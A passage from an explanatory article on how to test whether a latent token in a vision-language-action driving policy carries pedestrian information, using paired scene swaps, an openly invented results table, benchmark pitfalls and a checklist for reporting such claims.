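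To test the hypothetical policy, the experimenter renders every moment of the drive twice, once with the pedestrian and once without. The policy receives the images from one version and the token computed from the other. Unlike a fixed vector, this token stays up to date as the car moves.

The pedestrian's timing also matters. If the pedestrian sets off after a fixed time, a car slowed by the intervention could reach the crossing after the pedestrian has gone. *A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) avoids this by having the pedestrian set off when the car reaches a certain position.

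The experimenter measures three things. Braking onset is how far the car is from the crossing point when its deceleration first exceeds 1 metre per second squared. A collision is any contact with the pedestrian, and a needless stop is one with nobody in or about to enter the car's path. In the invented results below, each of the 100 scenes comes from a different route:

| Images | Token | Median braking onset | Collisions | Needless stops |
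|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian crosses | Policy's own | 21 m | 6 | – |
| Pedestrian crosses | Same scene without pedestrian | 15 m | 19 | – |
| Pedestrian crosses | Control swap | 20 m | 7 | – |
| Empty road | Policy's own | – | – | 3 |
| Empty road | Same scene with pedestrian | – | – | 31 |
| Empty road | Control swap | – | – | 5 |

Without the pedestrian information in the token, the car brakes 6 metres later and has 13 more collisions. If 15 scenes end in a collision only with the replaced token and 2 only with the policy's own token, the 95 per cent interval for the increase is about 5 to 21 percentage points. The car still avoids the pedestrian in 81 scenes, so the bypass path is often sufficient. On the empty road, the token can make the car stop for a pedestrian who isn't there, but usually doesn't.

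These results support the designers' claim, provided they don't present the token as the policy's only source of information about pedestrians.

An effect this large is easy to detect, but others can be much smaller. *Spatially Grounded Latent Lookahead for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) ran similar swaps on a robot policy over 2,402 episodes. Using latent content from another episode lowered successes from 2,255 to 2,218, a drop of 1.5 percentage points in the success rate. In a test of 200 episodes, that would be about three fewer successes. Even large effects can have wide intervals. The rise in collisions that Cercola and colleagues found with a stationary car came from 24 paired scenes, and its interval was 33.3 to 75.0 percentage points. They reran the unedited scenes to check that ordinary variation between runs couldn't explain the increase.

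The three measures are also more informative than an overall success rate. In *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026), zeroing top-ranked features in one part of a robot policy cut its success rate from 96.4 per cent to zero. The study attributes this drop to broad sensitivity rather than to the events that the features seemed to match. Because a car can avoid hitting anyone by never moving, collisions and needless stops also have to be reported together.

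Benchmark scores can also hide the effect of an intervention. Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues (2026) found in *Comfortably Stuck* that Bench2Drive's comfort score mostly measures how long a car stands still, with a correlation of 0.97 across eight models. The benchmark's default controller can also replace a model's steering with steering towards the next point on the route. They turned off this replacement on a 10-route subset and compared UniAD and VAD, two planners without a language model. UniAD's driving score fell from 53.42 to 19.76, while VAD's hardly changed. A rule that ignored all sensors and drove at a constant speed scored 48.57. An experimenter should therefore turn off the replacement and record both the planned trajectory and the car's actual path, because otherwise a token that makes the policy swerve could seem to have no effect.

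### What a published claim should report

A reader can judge a claim about a latent token if the study reports:

- the model version, the token's position and layer, and any path by which the planner can bypass it
- the definition of the quantity, the rival explanations and the result each one predicts, all written before the tests
- how the researchers chose the scenes, how many they left out, and whether any route appears in both the training and test data
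- the probe's score on the baseline alone and on the baseline with the token, including which inputs the baseline contains
- the source of every replacement token, how typical it is of real tokens, and the result of replacing a token with itself
- how the researchers found the steering direction, how many directions and strengths they tried, and what else changed in the plan
- the effect of control swaps and control directions of the same size
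- which correlations the test data break, and which ones remain
- the number of routes as well as scenes, with intervals that account for clustering by route
- braking onset, collisions and needless stops in closed loop, with the controller settings, the number of repeated runs and the rule that sets other road users moving
- the tests that failed or gave no clear answer, and any that the researchers didn't run
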